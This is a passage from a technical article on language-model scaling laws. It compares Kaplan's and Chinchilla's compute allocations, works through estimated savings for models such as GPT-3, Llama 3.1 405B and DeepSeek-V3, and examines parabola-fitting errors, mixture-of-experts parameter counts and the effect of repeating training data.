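| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.15 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 11 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| 2.5 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 26 | 19 | 10.5 |
| 10^25 | 46 | 33 | 17 |
| 10^26 | 130 | 90 | 39 |

Rounding alone raises the published estimate from 3.0 to 3.7, and the refit lowers it to 2.4. The gap widens with compute, mainly because the refitted data penalty shrinks faster as a developer adds text (β is 0.366 instead of 0.28). Kaplan's rule always recommends too little text at these budgets, and this error wastes less compute when the data penalty is smaller. Forethought summarises the result for forecasters as rough equality at 10^20 FLOP and a gain of about tenfold or more at frontier scales. The table shows how far above tenfold the gain could be at 10^26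 FLOP.

With the printed constants, the 46-fold saving at 10^25 FLOP comes from training at the formula's own optimum of 122 tokens per parameter. Developers know the Chinchilla rule as 20 tokens per parameter, which would give a 39-fold saving under the same constants. The refitted constants remove this discrepancy because their optimum at that budget is about 17 tokens per parameter.

Because the saving depends on scale, it also depends on whose budget is held fixed. The table fixes the budget of the developer who follows Kaplan. If that budget is Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the refitted constants give a saving of a factor of 6.6. Matching a compute-optimal run of that size under Kaplan's allocation takes about 10^25 FLOP, which is 17 times as much compute.

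### A model nobody trained

At 10^25 FLOP, Kaplan's formula gives a model of 6.4 trillion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, or 0.04 tokens per parameter. No known model resembles this, so a saving by a factor of 17 or 46 at that budget is measured against a hypothetical baseline.

The loss formula is also least reliable for models like this, since it fitted badly the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Kaplan's allocation falls below that ratio at about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. At larger budgets, the table may therefore understate the extra compute needed to follow Kaplan's allocation, but this would not show how much compute real developers wasted.

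The estimated saving also depends on which compute figure goes into Kaplan's formula. The formula is meant to take the amount a run would need with very small batches, which use compute efficiently but make training slow. A run uses about twice as much at the larger batch size that Kaplan and colleagues consider a reasonable compromise. Gundlach and colleagues put the developer's whole budget into the formula. Entering half the budget instead makes the recommended model 40 per cent smaller and gives it 66 per cent more text. This lowers the saving at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP about as much as refitting the constants does, from 3.7 to 2.2 with the printed constants and from 2.4 to 1.5 with the refitted ones.

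### What GPT-3's allocation cost

GPT-3 is a better test of how much compute the old practice wasted, because OpenAI actually trained it, with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Under Kaplan's formula, the same 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP would have trained a model of about 510 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. GPT-3 was therefore much less extreme than the formula, with 1.7 tokens per parameter instead of 0.2.

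With the refitted constants, GPT-3's parameter penalty is 0.059 nats and its data penalty is 0.132, for a total reducible loss of 0.191. A run with the best split between parameters and data would reach the same loss with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, by training a model of about 41 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens. GPT-3 used 1.6 times as much compute. If OpenAI had used all of that compute with the best split, the loss would have been only about 0.016 nats lower.

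With the printed constants, GPT-3's data penalty is 0.251 nats and the compute saving is a factor of 3.0. A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would match GPT-3's loss. The unrounded original constants give an intermediate factor of 2.4. The estimates differ this much because each set of constants puts GPT-3 at a different distance from the optimum. At GPT-3's compute budget, the best ratio is about 19 tokens per parameter with the refitted constants and 87 with the printed ones.

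The same calculation works for other large models that predate Chinchilla. The sizes and token counts below come from Hoffmann and colleagues, except for PaLM's token count, which follows from the ratio Ho and colleagues report.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Saving, printed constants | Saving, refitted constants | Refitted saving had it followed Kaplan's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
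| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 3.9 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 6.3 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 3.6 | 1.7 | 10.5 |

All five models did better than a model sized by Kaplan's formula would have done with the same compute. MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, did worst. It was trained on only half a token per parameter. PaLM used about three times as much compute as MT-NLG but wasted a smaller share of it, because Google trained it on almost three times as much text.

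These figures are approximate because the developers used different text and tokenizers, and the Chinchilla constants describe only one team's models and data. There is also no direct measurement to check them against. Hoffmann and colleagues did not look for the smallest training run that would have matched Gopher. The refitted constants predict that a model of about 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens would match it with half the compute. At 10^21 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues also compared a model of the size Kaplan recommended with one of the size they recommended, and theirs was clearly better. This is evidence that their rule saves compute at that budget, where all three sets of constants put the saving below a factor of two.

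### Why the two published estimates differ

At PaLM's compute budget, the formula from Gundlach and colleagues gives a 26-fold saving, while Ho and colleagues give a 4-fold saving. Both compare Kaplan with Chinchilla, but they seem to have used different parts of Kaplan's work.

The familiar recommendation, that parameters should grow as C^0.73, is a power law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to the best model size at each compute budget. Kaplan's work also contains a formula for loss in terms of parameters and tokens:

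L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

with α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. This one describes models trained on a limited dataset until they stop improving, so it was not meant for dividing a compute budget. If one uses it that way anyway, the best model size grows only as C^0.58. At GPT-3's budget it gives 171 billion parameters on 308 billion tokens, almost exactly the real GPT-3. At PaLM's budget it gives 565 billion parameters on 740 billion tokens, close to the real PaLM.

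Ho and colleagues describe minimising a loss function of this kind and remark that GPT-3 and PaLM were close to what Kaplan recommended. That is true of Kaplan's formula in parameters and tokens, but not of the C^0.73 rule. Ho and colleagues do not print their constants, so we can only infer which ones they used. Putting the 565-billion-parameter model into the Chinchilla formula with the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper gives a 3.8-fold saving, close to their 4. The refitted constants give 1.8.

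They say that they matched the lowest loss under Kaplan's own formula, which is 1.52 nats at PaLM's budget. This cannot be taken literally with the original Chinchilla constants, which put the irreducible loss at 1.69 nats, so no amount of compute would reach 1.52. More likely, they took the split between parameters and data from Kaplan and the loss from Chinchilla, as Gundlach and colleagues did.

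### What developers would have done instead

To estimate how much compute the Chinchilla rule saved, we need to know how developers would have split their compute budgets between model size and training data without the Chinchilla results. We have records of this for models trained before 2022, but we have to guess for later ones. The table gives four guesses for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

| Allocation without Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Saving, printed constants | Saving, refitted constants |
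|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's C^0.73 rule | 6.4 trillion | 260 billion | 46 | 17 |
| GPT-3's 300 billion tokens for every model | 5.6 trillion | 300 billion | 37 | 13 |
| Kaplan's formula in parameters and tokens | 1.2 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter | 1.0 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 3.6 | 1.6 |

Some evidence supports the more pessimistic guesses. Hoffmann and colleagues observed that most large models after GPT-3 had grown in size but were still trained on about 300 billion tokens. A developer who kept doing this would have ended up close to the C^0.73 rule without consulting it. But PaLM is evidence against this, because its developers had already moved to 780 billion tokens, probably without knowing the Chinchilla results, and kept nearly the same ratio of parameters to tokens as GPT-3. It also seems unlikely that anyone would have used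 10^25 FLOP to train a model with 25 parameters per token without first trying a smaller one on more text.

The estimated saving depends more on which alternative the Chinchilla rule is compared with than on which constants are used. At 10^25 FLOP, replacing the printed constants with the refitted ones lowers the saving by a factor of two to three, while replacing Kaplan's rule with GPT-3's ratio lowers it by a factor of more than ten. Whether the saving grows with compute also depends on the alternative. If developers had kept GPT-3's ratio, the refitted constants would give a saving of a factor of 1.6 both at GPT-3's budget and at one 32 times larger. Most of the growth in the formula of Gundlach and colleagues comes from assuming that developers would have followed the C^0.73 rule however unusual the resulting models became.

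Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which recipe many developers used, so they say their calculation is not causal evidence. Ho and colleagues warn that gains from better scaling laws depend on the scale of the run. It is therefore not safe to apply either multiplier, 3.7 or 4, to larger models. The refitted constants give a saving of between 1.6 and 2.9 times for the five models in the earlier table, and that range at least applies to training runs that took place.

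## What is known about the rule at the largest training runs

Savings calculated at 10^25 FLOP are extrapolated from experiments that used thousands of times less compute. Hoffmann and colleagues compared model sizes at nine compute budgets, the largest of which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and checked the result with one larger run, Chinchilla. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

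| Evidence | Largest compute (FLOP) | Factor up to Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | Factor up to Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed budgets | 3 × 10^21 | 13,000 | 170,000 |
| Meta's experiments for Llama 3 | 10^22 | 3,800 | 50,000 |
| Chinchilla, a single run | 5.9 × 10^23 | 65 | 850 |

The gap is likely to widen. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch's trend line reaches about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Pretraining compute has grown less steadily than these totals suggest. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article from autumn 2025, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and an Epoch analyst expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

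The claim that the rule "holds" at this scale could mean that the loss formula still predicts losses accurately, that about 20 tokens per parameter is still the best ratio, or that developers still train at that ratio. One of these can be true when another is false. For instance, the formula could be accurate but have exponents that put the best ratio far from 20.

### How Meta sized Llama 3.1 405B

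Llama 3.1 405B is one of the few very large models whose developer explained how it divided compute between parameters and tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes a version of the fixed-budget method, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters and budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. A power law fitted to the minima of the parabolas gave an optimal token count of 0.29 × C^0.53, where C is the compute budget in FLOP. Extrapolating to the planned 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter.

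Putting the printed constants into that power law gives only 10.5 trillion tokens. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the exponent as 0.537, which yields 15.8 trillion. The third decimal place changes the result by about five trillion tokens because the law raises the whole compute budget to that exponent. A real error of 0.007 in the slope would matter less, because Meta's experiments fix the position of the line near 10^22 FLOP. Changing the slope by 0.007 from that point changes the token count at the target budget by about 6 per cent.

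Meta also noticed that the loss curves became flatter around the minimum as budgets grew. It concluded that small departures from the optimum would matter little, and chose 405 billion parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the budget allows about 15.6 trillion tokens for a model of that size, or 39 per parameter.

The Chinchilla formula predicts this flattening. With the refitted constants, missing the best ratio by a factor of five raises the predicted loss by 0.05 nats at 6 × 10^18 FLOP and by only 0.003 nats at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but it wastes the same share of compute at both budgets.

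Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended 520 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens for a budget of 3.43 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly below Meta's. Meta's fit gave a smaller model with roughly twice as many tokens per parameter. The two teams trained on different text, and their tokens hold different amounts of it. Meta's new tokenizer, for example, averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's, so each token holds about 24% more text. But part of the disagreement seems to come from the fitted parabolas.

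### Where a fitted parabola goes wrong

At a fixed budget, the graph of loss against the logarithm of model size is not a parabola. Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size, so that w is zero at the optimum. There αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, as in the derivation of the rule, and if K stands for that common value, the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + K·[e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β]

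Close to the optimum, this is approximately

L ≈ L_min + ½K(α + β)·[w² + (β − α)w³/3]

The w² term alone would give a parabola, but the w³ term makes the curve lopsided unless α equals β. If α is larger, the loss rises faster for models that are too small than for models that are too large. A parabola is symmetrical, so in that case the best-fitting one has its minimum on the gentler side, at a model size above the true optimum.

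The same expansion gives the size of the error. Suppose a team tests 15 model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1/k to k times the best size. The parabola's lowest point is then at about w = (α − β)(ln k)²/8.8. With the printed Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 and k = 8, w is 0.029, so the parabola recommends a model about 3 per cent too large and 3 per cent too little text. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, an earlier web version of the study, reports a 2.9 per cent shortfall in tokens from a noise-free simulation with those settings.

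The shortfall grows with a wider range of tested sizes and with a more lopsided curve. In simulations by Czech and colleagues, it reached 23 per cent when α was three times β and k was 16. Because the percentage is the same at every budget, the exponent is still correct and only the level of the line is wrong.

Choosing the wrong range of model sizes causes errors even when α equals β. Far from the optimum, the true loss curve rises more steeply than a parabola, so if most of the tested models lie on one side of the optimum, the fitted minimum moves towards that side. The fitted exponent is still right if the range is off-centre by the same factor at every budget, but if the range drifts further off-centre as budgets grow, the exponent is also wrong, and the error grows with the distance extrapolated.

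Czech and colleagues recovered Meta's data points from the published chart and fitted them in two ways, with parabolas and with a direct fit of the whole loss formula. The parabolas reproduced Meta's exponent but put the best token count at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP about 60 per cent higher than the direct fit did. According to the direct fit, the parabolas' allocation has too few parameters, and the best allocation could reach the same loss with 6.5 per cent less compute. The 90 per cent interval, which they give in dollars, corresponds to a saving of about 2 to 13 per cent.

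Lopsidedness explains almost none of this discrepancy. In the direct fit to Meta's data, α and β are within about 3 per cent of each other, and the slight imbalance would have lowered the token count instead of raising it. A simulation with those exponents and a drifting range of sizes wasted only 0.2 per cent of the budget. Nearly all of the discrepancy between the two methods disappeared when Czech and colleagues removed points that were too far to one side and budgets whose curves were too flat to have a clear minimum.

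Dividing Meta's 16.55 trillion tokens by 1.6 gives about 10.3 trillion. With the same compute budget, the model would then have roughly 610 billion parameters, or 17 tokens per parameter. The refitted Chinchilla constants give an optimum of 620 billion parameters and 10.2 trillion tokens at that budget. Two long extrapolations agree this closely partly by luck, but their agreement removes the main reason to think that Meta's experiments contradicted the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

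The 6.5 per cent is the gap between two extrapolations from the same small runs. Czech and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla formula is correct, and nobody has trained the 610-billion-parameter model to see whether it would beat Meta's. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, the parabolas' allocation wasted 37.9 per cent of the budget, judged by the direct fit, and 12.5 per cent after the same cleaning.

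### How far the best ratio could drift

The best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute as C^(1−2a), so a small difference in the model-size exponent a becomes a large difference in the ratio when compute grows 10,000- to 100,000-fold. Czech and colleagues collected published exponents, including several for Transformers trained on web text. The table combines some of these with Meta's exponent and the refitted Chinchilla exponent. In every row, the best ratio is assumed to be 20 at 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

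| Source of the exponent | a | Best ratio at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Best ratio at 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, early data | 0.450 | 51 | 67 |
| OLMo, Transformer version | 0.458 | 44 | 55 |
| Llama 3, Meta's parabolas | 0.463 | 40 | 49 |
| Chinchilla, refitted | 0.513 | 16 | 15 |
| DeepSeek, later data | 0.524 | 13 | 11 |
| Transformer baseline in a study of xLSTM | 0.575 | 5 | 3 |

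Some of this spread probably reflects real differences between datasets, and some of it comes from the fitting. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, refitted scaling laws with different formulas, optimisers and error measures, then extrapolated each fit to the budget of Llama 3 405B. Every choice it tested affected the result. A developer at 5 × 10^26 FLOP who trusts the published exponents can therefore justify almost any ratio from 3 to 67. Most of these ratios would waste only a modest amount of compute. If the best ratio is 15, training at 49 takes about 13 per cent more compute than necessary, and training at 3 takes about 26 per cent more.

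Hoffmann and colleagues assumed a power law with a constant exponent, although their results curved slightly, with the best model size growing more slowly at higher budgets. They left the curvature to future work. A software check by Czech and colleagues gave results consistent with it. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 217 of the reconstructed runs, all below 10^21 FLOP, and got an exponent of 0.56 to 0.57, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues had found 0.51 with the larger runs included. Extrapolated to Meta's budget, one of these fits gives 1.3 trillion parameters and 4.7 trillion tokens, or about 4 tokens per parameter. The fits differ in other details, and nobody proposes using this one to plan a run, but it shows how much the answer can depend on the largest experiments included. If the curvature continues beyond the experimental range, the best ratio of tokens to parameters for today's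 largest runs is higher than a constant exponent implies.

As for the loss formula, Meta's benchmark forecasts offer some evidence that performance is predictable across large increases in training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta first used its small runs to relate training compute to the probability a model gives to correct answers, then related that probability to accuracy with the help of the larger Llama 2 models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast extrapolated over nearly four orders of magnitude in compute and only slightly underestimated the accuracy of the finished 405-billion-parameter model.

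That is encouraging for anyone forecasting well-allocated runs, but it does little to support the efficiency estimates. Those depend on how much worse the loss gets when the allocation is wrong, which a forecast that covers only the best allocations cannot test. Accuracy also levels off near its ceiling, so a sizeable error in the predicted loss may barely change the predicted accuracy.

### What counts as a parameter in a mixture-of-experts model

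All the models in those fits are dense, so every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel blocks called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number active for each token determines the compute. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) defines the active parameters as those in the attention layers, the ordinary dense layers, the chosen experts and any shared expert that processes every token, excluding embeddings. Excluding embeddings misled Kaplan and colleagues with small models, but the embedding table in Llama 3.1 405B holds only about 2.1 billion parameters, half a per cent of the total.

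DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is 22 tokens per total parameter, which is close to the Chinchilla rule of about 20, but 400 per active parameter, which is about 20 times the rule.

DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 22 training tokens per total parameter has no basis in the Chinchilla rule's derivation. The derivation puts the compute for training N parameters on D tokens at 6ND. For DeepSeek-V3, this gives the right compute, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, only if N counts active parameters. Using total parameters gives a figure 18 times too high. But the active count does not work in the loss formula, because a mixture-of-experts model performs better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

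Confusing the two parameter counts is a serious problem for analysts who use the formula to measure efficiency. With the refitted constants and 37 billion parameters, the formula predicts a reducible loss of 0.133 nats, which a dense run that splits its compute well between parameters and data would reach with 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. With 671 billion parameters, it predicts 0.069 nats, which the same kind of run would reach with 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The choice of parameter count therefore changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 40, far more than the choice between the original and refitted constants.

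Researchers have fitted separate scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent and the University of Macau, argues that scaling laws for dense models do not apply to them. It treats total size, active size, data, the number of active experts and the share of shared experts as separate variables. In its fits, the best share of active parameters shrinks as total parameters grow. If that holds, tokens per total parameter and tokens per active parameter cannot both stay constant as models get bigger.

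*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that, at a fixed budget, adding experts shifts the optimum towards fewer active parameters and more tokens. Some of DeepSeek-V3's 400 tokens per active parameter may therefore be compute-optimal for its design, so the ratio alone does not show how much the model was overtrained. The paper also finds that mixture-of-experts models save compute compared with dense ones, and that the saving grows with the number of experts. Earlier work had suggested that this advantage fades in very large models, but Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that the earlier work trained every model on the same number of tokens, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

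One part of the Chinchilla rule may still hold in scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models. According to a short overview in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), the published results support growing data and active parameters together, and under some conditions adding experts mainly changes the law's constants, not its exponents. Each design would then have its own roughly constant ratio of tokens to active parameters, above 20.

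The experiments behind such laws can be very small. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted rules for the learning rate and batch size of mixture-of-experts models on runs of up to 10^20 FLOP and tested them at 3 × 10^20. The rules worked for models with 4.7 to 10.9 per cent of their parameters active, a range that includes DeepSeek-V3's 5.5 per cent. But DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 11,000 times as much compute as the test used.

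### What developers do

Large developers have more clearly adopted Chinchilla's method than its recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. Czech and colleagues list DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisations that have fitted parabolas at fixed compute budgets, using their own models and data. The last column of this table gives the best ratio for a dense model with the same compute, calculated from the refitted constants.

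| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Best dense ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 | 17 |

Meta aimed for the compute-optimal allocation with its 405-billion-parameter model but trained it at twice the textbook ratio of tokens to parameters. If the refitted constants are right, this took about 7 per cent more compute than necessary. The ratio for dense models can't be used to estimate how much extra compute DeepSeek-V3's allocation used, because a compute-optimal dense model with the same budget would have had about 180 billion parameters and seen only 3.1 trillion tokens.

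Czech and colleagues write that developers still often train their largest models near the compute-optimal point, but deliberately train small and medium-sized models on more text to make them cheaper to run. The claim about the largest models is plausible, but Llama 3.1 405B is the only recent model in the table that supports it. Some developers may also have too little unique text to reach the ratio they would prefer.

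The companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 do not publish parameter or token counts. Outsiders can estimate the training compute of such a model from the chips and time its developer used, but they have to assume an allocation rule to estimate its tokens-per-parameter ratio. Estimates that assume the Chinchilla rule therefore cannot be used as evidence that developers follow it.

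## Repeating data when unique text runs short

The Chinchilla rule assumes that a developer can always find more fresh text. Its derivation lets the number of tokens grow with the budget and counts every token the same, whether or not the model has already seen it. At Grok 4's budget of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter means a dense model of about 2 trillion parameters trained on 41 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run with ten times the compute would need about 129 trillion.

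Whether that much text exists depends on how good it has to be. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, cited a forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, though Meta still found enough text for Llama 3.1 405B that year. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, write that developers have now exhausted the high-quality public text used for frontier training. Strict filters greatly reduce the supply. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 178 billion tokens of web text. Keeping only the most predictable quarter left 44 billion, and removing overlapping passages instead left 21 billion.

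### What a repeated token is worth

A developer who runs out of text can train on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of C4 for up to 900 billion tokens and up to 1,500 passes. In some experiments they fixed the amount of unique text and varied the model size and number of passes. In others they fixed the compute, model size and total tokens, and varied how many of the tokens were unique.

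Repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to about four passes. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained once on 178 billion, and their scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly. By the paper's own constants, however, a run on new text could have reached that higher loss with about 17 per cent less compute.

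To describe the decline, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the token count in the Chinchilla formula with effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the mix of fresh and repeated text:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" assumes that each pass teaches the model a fixed fraction of what it has not yet learned from a token, so the value of further passes decays exponentially. The paper's fit gave R* = 15.4. At that value, four passes are worth as much as 3.7U fresh tokens, and sixteen are worth as much as 10.6U. However long training continues, effective data cannot exceed 16.4U.

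The formula has a second correction, for models that are too large for the available text. Muennighoff and colleagues reasoned that adding a billion parameters helps little if a smaller model has already learned the few sentences available. They took the model size that the Chinchilla rule prescribes for the unique text alone and treated every parameter above it as surplus. Surplus parameters lose value in the same way as repeated tokens, but about three times as fast, with a constant of 5.3. A developer short of text should therefore put most extra compute into more passes over the text and the rest into a larger model.

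They also tried adding Python code to offset the shortage of text. Code could make up half of the training tokens without lowering scores on natural-language tasks. They estimated that doubling the data this way and training on it four times would be about as good as starting with eight times as much unique text.

### A run with ten trillion unique tokens

With Muennighoff and colleagues' constants, the best ratio when text is unlimited is 19.6 tokens per parameter. A developer with 10 trillion unique tokens and Grok 4's compute budget who used that ratio would train a model with 2.1 trillion parameters and make about four passes over the text. The 40 trillion tokens processed would be as useful as 38 trillion unique ones. With ten times the compute, increasing parameters and processed tokens by the same factor would require nearly 13 passes, and the 128 trillion tokens processed would be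 only as useful as 92 trillion unique ones.

The table shows how the best allocation changes. The last column gives the budget at which a run with unlimited fresh text would reach the same loss.

| Budget (FLOP) | Allocation | Parameters | Passes | Effective data | Equivalent fresh-text budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | Chinchilla split | 2.1 trillion | 4.0 | 38 trillion | 3.8 × 10^26 |
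| 5 × 10^26 | Best with both corrections | 1.7 trillion | 4.9 | 44 trillion | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Best with the data correction only | 2.3 trillion | 3.6 | 34 trillion | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| 5 × 10^27 | Chinchilla split | 6.5 trillion | 12.8 | 92 trillion | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 5 × 10^27 | Best with both corrections | 4.5 trillion | 18 | 114 trillion | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 5 × 10^27 | Best with the data correction only | 9.0 trillion | 9.2 | 74 trillion | 3.7 × 10^27 |

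In the rows for the Chinchilla split, the loss includes both corrections. At the smaller budget, the data limit and the choice of allocation hardly matter. At the larger budget, the two corrections together reduce the run's effective compute to about a third of its nominal compute.

The table also shows why parameters and tokens no longer grow equally. With both corrections, ten times the compute multiplies the best model size by only 2.6, instead of 3.2, and the number of passes over the data by 3.8. If surplus parameters keep their full value, model size grows more than the number of passes, by a factor of 3.9 compared with 2.6.

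Whether adding parameters works better than repeating text therefore depends on the surplus-parameter correction. Consider a developer who starts from the Chinchilla split at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and uses the whole tenfold increase in compute for either extra passes or extra parameters. With the correction, extra passes lower the reducible loss to 0.040 nats, and extra parameters lower it to 0.044. Without the correction, extra parameters do better, lowering it to 0.035 nats, compared with 0.038 for extra passes.

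### The dispute over surplus parameters

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the surplus-parameter correction came from a poor baseline. Muennighoff and colleagues took the basic constants of the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues' published C4 results and fitted only the two decay constants to their own runs. In the 29 runs that repeated no data, where the Chinchilla formula ought to work well, the borrowed constants explained 71 per cent of the variance, compared with 99 per cent for constants fitted to those runs.

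With the better baseline, the decay constant for surplus parameters rose from 5.3 to about 3,300. At that value, surplus parameters lose practically nothing, so the correction disappears. The advice then changes from training smaller models with more passes over the data to training larger models with fewer passes.

The refit is persuasive, but it does not account for a test that Muennighoff and colleagues ran. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, they trained one model with the allocation that was optimal under their formula and another with the Chinchilla allocation. The first model had 27 per cent fewer parameters and reached a lower loss. The most detailed formula that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the 2023 runs predicts that the Chinchilla model would do better, by about 0.003 nats. That margin is too small to refute either side, and one pair of models cannot locate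 an optimum. Still, the test used about 300 times as much compute as the largest run that Lovelace and colleagues used to check their own advice.

Galactica's developers trained the 120-billion-parameter science model for 4.25 passes over 106 billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated that a model with 40 billion parameters trained for nearly 13 passes would have been better. They warned that their constants came from web text and might not suit scientific text.

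### When repetition does harm

In the 2023 formula, effective data can level off but never fall, so an extra pass is at worst useless. In practice, extra passes can cause overfitting, meaning that the model starts to memorise its training text and its loss on unseen text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this, for instance in models trained for 44 passes, and removed such runs from their fit where they could identify them. They argued that developers can prevent the harm by stopping earlier, using a smaller model or applying better regularisation (techniques that discourage memorisation).

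Lovelace and colleagues model the harm directly, because it affects which allocation is best. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. Their formula counts repeated tokens as fully useful and then adds a penalty. In its simplest form, this is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1+R))^β + P·R·N/U

The penalty for repeating data rises with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. A formula with this penalty explained 95 per cent of the variance in repeated-data runs, while the effective-data formula explained 58 per cent. A version with four fitted constants explained 99 per cent, and in that version the penalty grew faster than the number of repeats.

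In that four-constant version, the best number of passes over 200 million unique tokens is about 12 for a model of 125 million parameters, 8 for one of 250 million and 5 for one of 500 million. Training for more passes than that makes the model worse. As the budget increases, the best allocation eventually combines a larger model with fewer passes.

Lovelace and colleagues then trained models using the compute allocations that three formulas recommended. They refitted the Chinchilla and effective-data formulas to their own runs, which left the effective-data formula with almost no correction for surplus parameters. The table gives the loss in nats, converted from their published scores.

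| Unique tokens and budget | Chinchilla formula | Effective-data formula | Additive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10^18 FLOP | 280M parameters, 12 passes: 3.23 | 500M, 7 passes: 3.17 | 700M, 5 passes: 3.13 |
| 500 million, 10^19 FLOP | 390M, 8 passes: 2.94 | 550M, 6 passes: 2.93 | 700M, 5 passes: 2.92 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10^19 FLOP | 700M, 10 passes: 3.02 | 950M, 7 passes: 2.96 | 2.2B, 3 passes: 2.88 |

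With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the compute budget made the models based on the Chinchilla and effective-data formulas worse. Only those based on the additive-penalty formula improved. These tests are stronger evidence than a close fit to existing runs, because a formula can fit past losses well and still lead to a poor allocation.

It is much less clear when repetition becomes harmful in a frontier run. For a model of 2 trillion parameters trained for four passes over 10 trillion tokens, the simplest version of the penalty is 0.014 nats. The four-constant version gives 0.56 nats, about ten times the reducible loss that Muennighoff and colleagues' constants predict for such a run. The two versions agree well on small models, but they differ by a factor of 40 when extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude in model size. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm their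 exponents at frontier scale.

The size of the penalty also depends on how a team trains its models. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the simple version to the 2023 runs, the coefficient P was about an eighth of its value in their own runs. They had used one learning rate and one batch size for all their models, and untuned settings of that kind distorted Kaplan's allocation. Their result does not seem to depend on the choice of web text, though, since repeating the study on a collection filtered for educational content changed P by only 5 per cent.

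### Scarce text within a larger mixture

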